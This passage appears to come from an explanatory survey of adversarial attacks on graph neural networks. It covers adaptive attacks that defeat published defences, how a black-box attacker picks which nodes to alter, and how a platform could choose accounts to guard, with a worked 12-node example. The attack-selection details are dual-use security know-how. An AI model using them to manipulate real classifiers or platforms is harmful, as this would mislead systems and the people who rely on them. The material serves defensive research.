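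Testing defences against existing attacks unchanged would not be enough either. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) attacked seven defences with edge changes designed for each one. All seven defences were less robust than their original papers had reported, and an ordinary GCN did better than some of them. SVD-GCN, which filters noise by replacing the matrix of edges with a simpler, low-rank approximation, fell to 24% accuracy in one setting and 9% in another.

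Tailoring an attack to a defence usually requires knowing the defence. A strict black-box attacker might not know it, but could prepare for likely ones. Against a Soft Median, it could keep the altered features within the normal range and alter several nodes in the same small neighbourhood. It would have to find groups of nodes that work only when altered together, which greedy selection can miss. GC-RWCS is poorly suited to this because it excludes the neighbours of nodes it has already picked and assumes that one altered node is enough. InfMax-Unif with a higher cap would be easier to adapt.

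### Which accounts should a platform guard?

A platform might be able to use the influence scores that help an attacker pick accounts to decide which accounts to protect, for example with stricter login checks. No published study seems to have tested this defense with RWCS, GC-RWCS or InfMax scores.

Tao, Cao and colleagues (2023) provide the nearest evidence in *Graph Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness*. They assume that a platform can protect some nodes in advance, so that nobody can add or remove links at those nodes. They count a node as certified if its prediction provably survives any permitted set of edge changes. Protecting 5% of the nodes raised the share of certified nodes by 79%, 294% and 100% on three datasets. These are relative increases, so an increase of 294% would take a share from 10% to about 39%.

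Tao and colleagues choose the nodes by estimating how much guarding each one would improve the worst-case lead of the correct class, summed over the graph. The estimate requires the model and its predictions, which a platform has. The result shows that guarding a small, well-chosen set can help a great deal against changes to links, but not against an attacker who takes over an account and rewrites only its profile.

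Reusing an attack rule as a list of accounts to guard could also fail, because an attacker can switch to substitutes. Take the 12-node graph with one layer, a threshold of 0.3, an attacker who can alter any two unguarded nodes, and no degree limit:

| Guarded nodes | Attacker's best pair | Nodes flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | $a_1$, $b$ | 9 |
| $a_1$ | $a_2$, $b$ | 9 |
| $b$ | $a_1$, $y_1$ | 7 |
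| $a_1$, $b$ | $a_2$, $y_1$ | 7 |
| $a_1$, $a_2$ | $b$, $y_1$ | 4 |

Guarding $a_1$ alone, which GC-RWCS ranks joint first, achieves nothing because $a_2$ influences the same six nodes. Guarding both GC-RWCS picks, $a_1$ and $b$, still leaves seven nodes exposed. The best pair to guard is $a_1$ and $a_2$, which RWCS picks. An attacker who perturbs both of these nodes wastes effort on the overlap, but a defender has to guard both. A platform should therefore recalculate the attacker's best response after each account it guards, instead of working down a single ranking.

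It could do this more accurately than any attacker in this setting because it has the model's scores and the known classes. It can use them to estimate each node's threshold and simulate attacks on the accounts that an attacker is most likely to take over, including those with reused passwords. The graph-only scores would still help narrow millions of accounts to a manageable list.

The scores could also help decide which messages to intercept. Scholten and colleagues propose, as future work, blocking messages from central nodes more often than others. In the earlier example, raising $p_a$ from 0.794 to 0.9 for one influential neighbour would cut the chance of its message reaching the target from 0.142 to 0.069. The model would also use less of that neighbour's information, so the added protection would have to outweigh the loss of accuracy at every node that relies on that neighbour.
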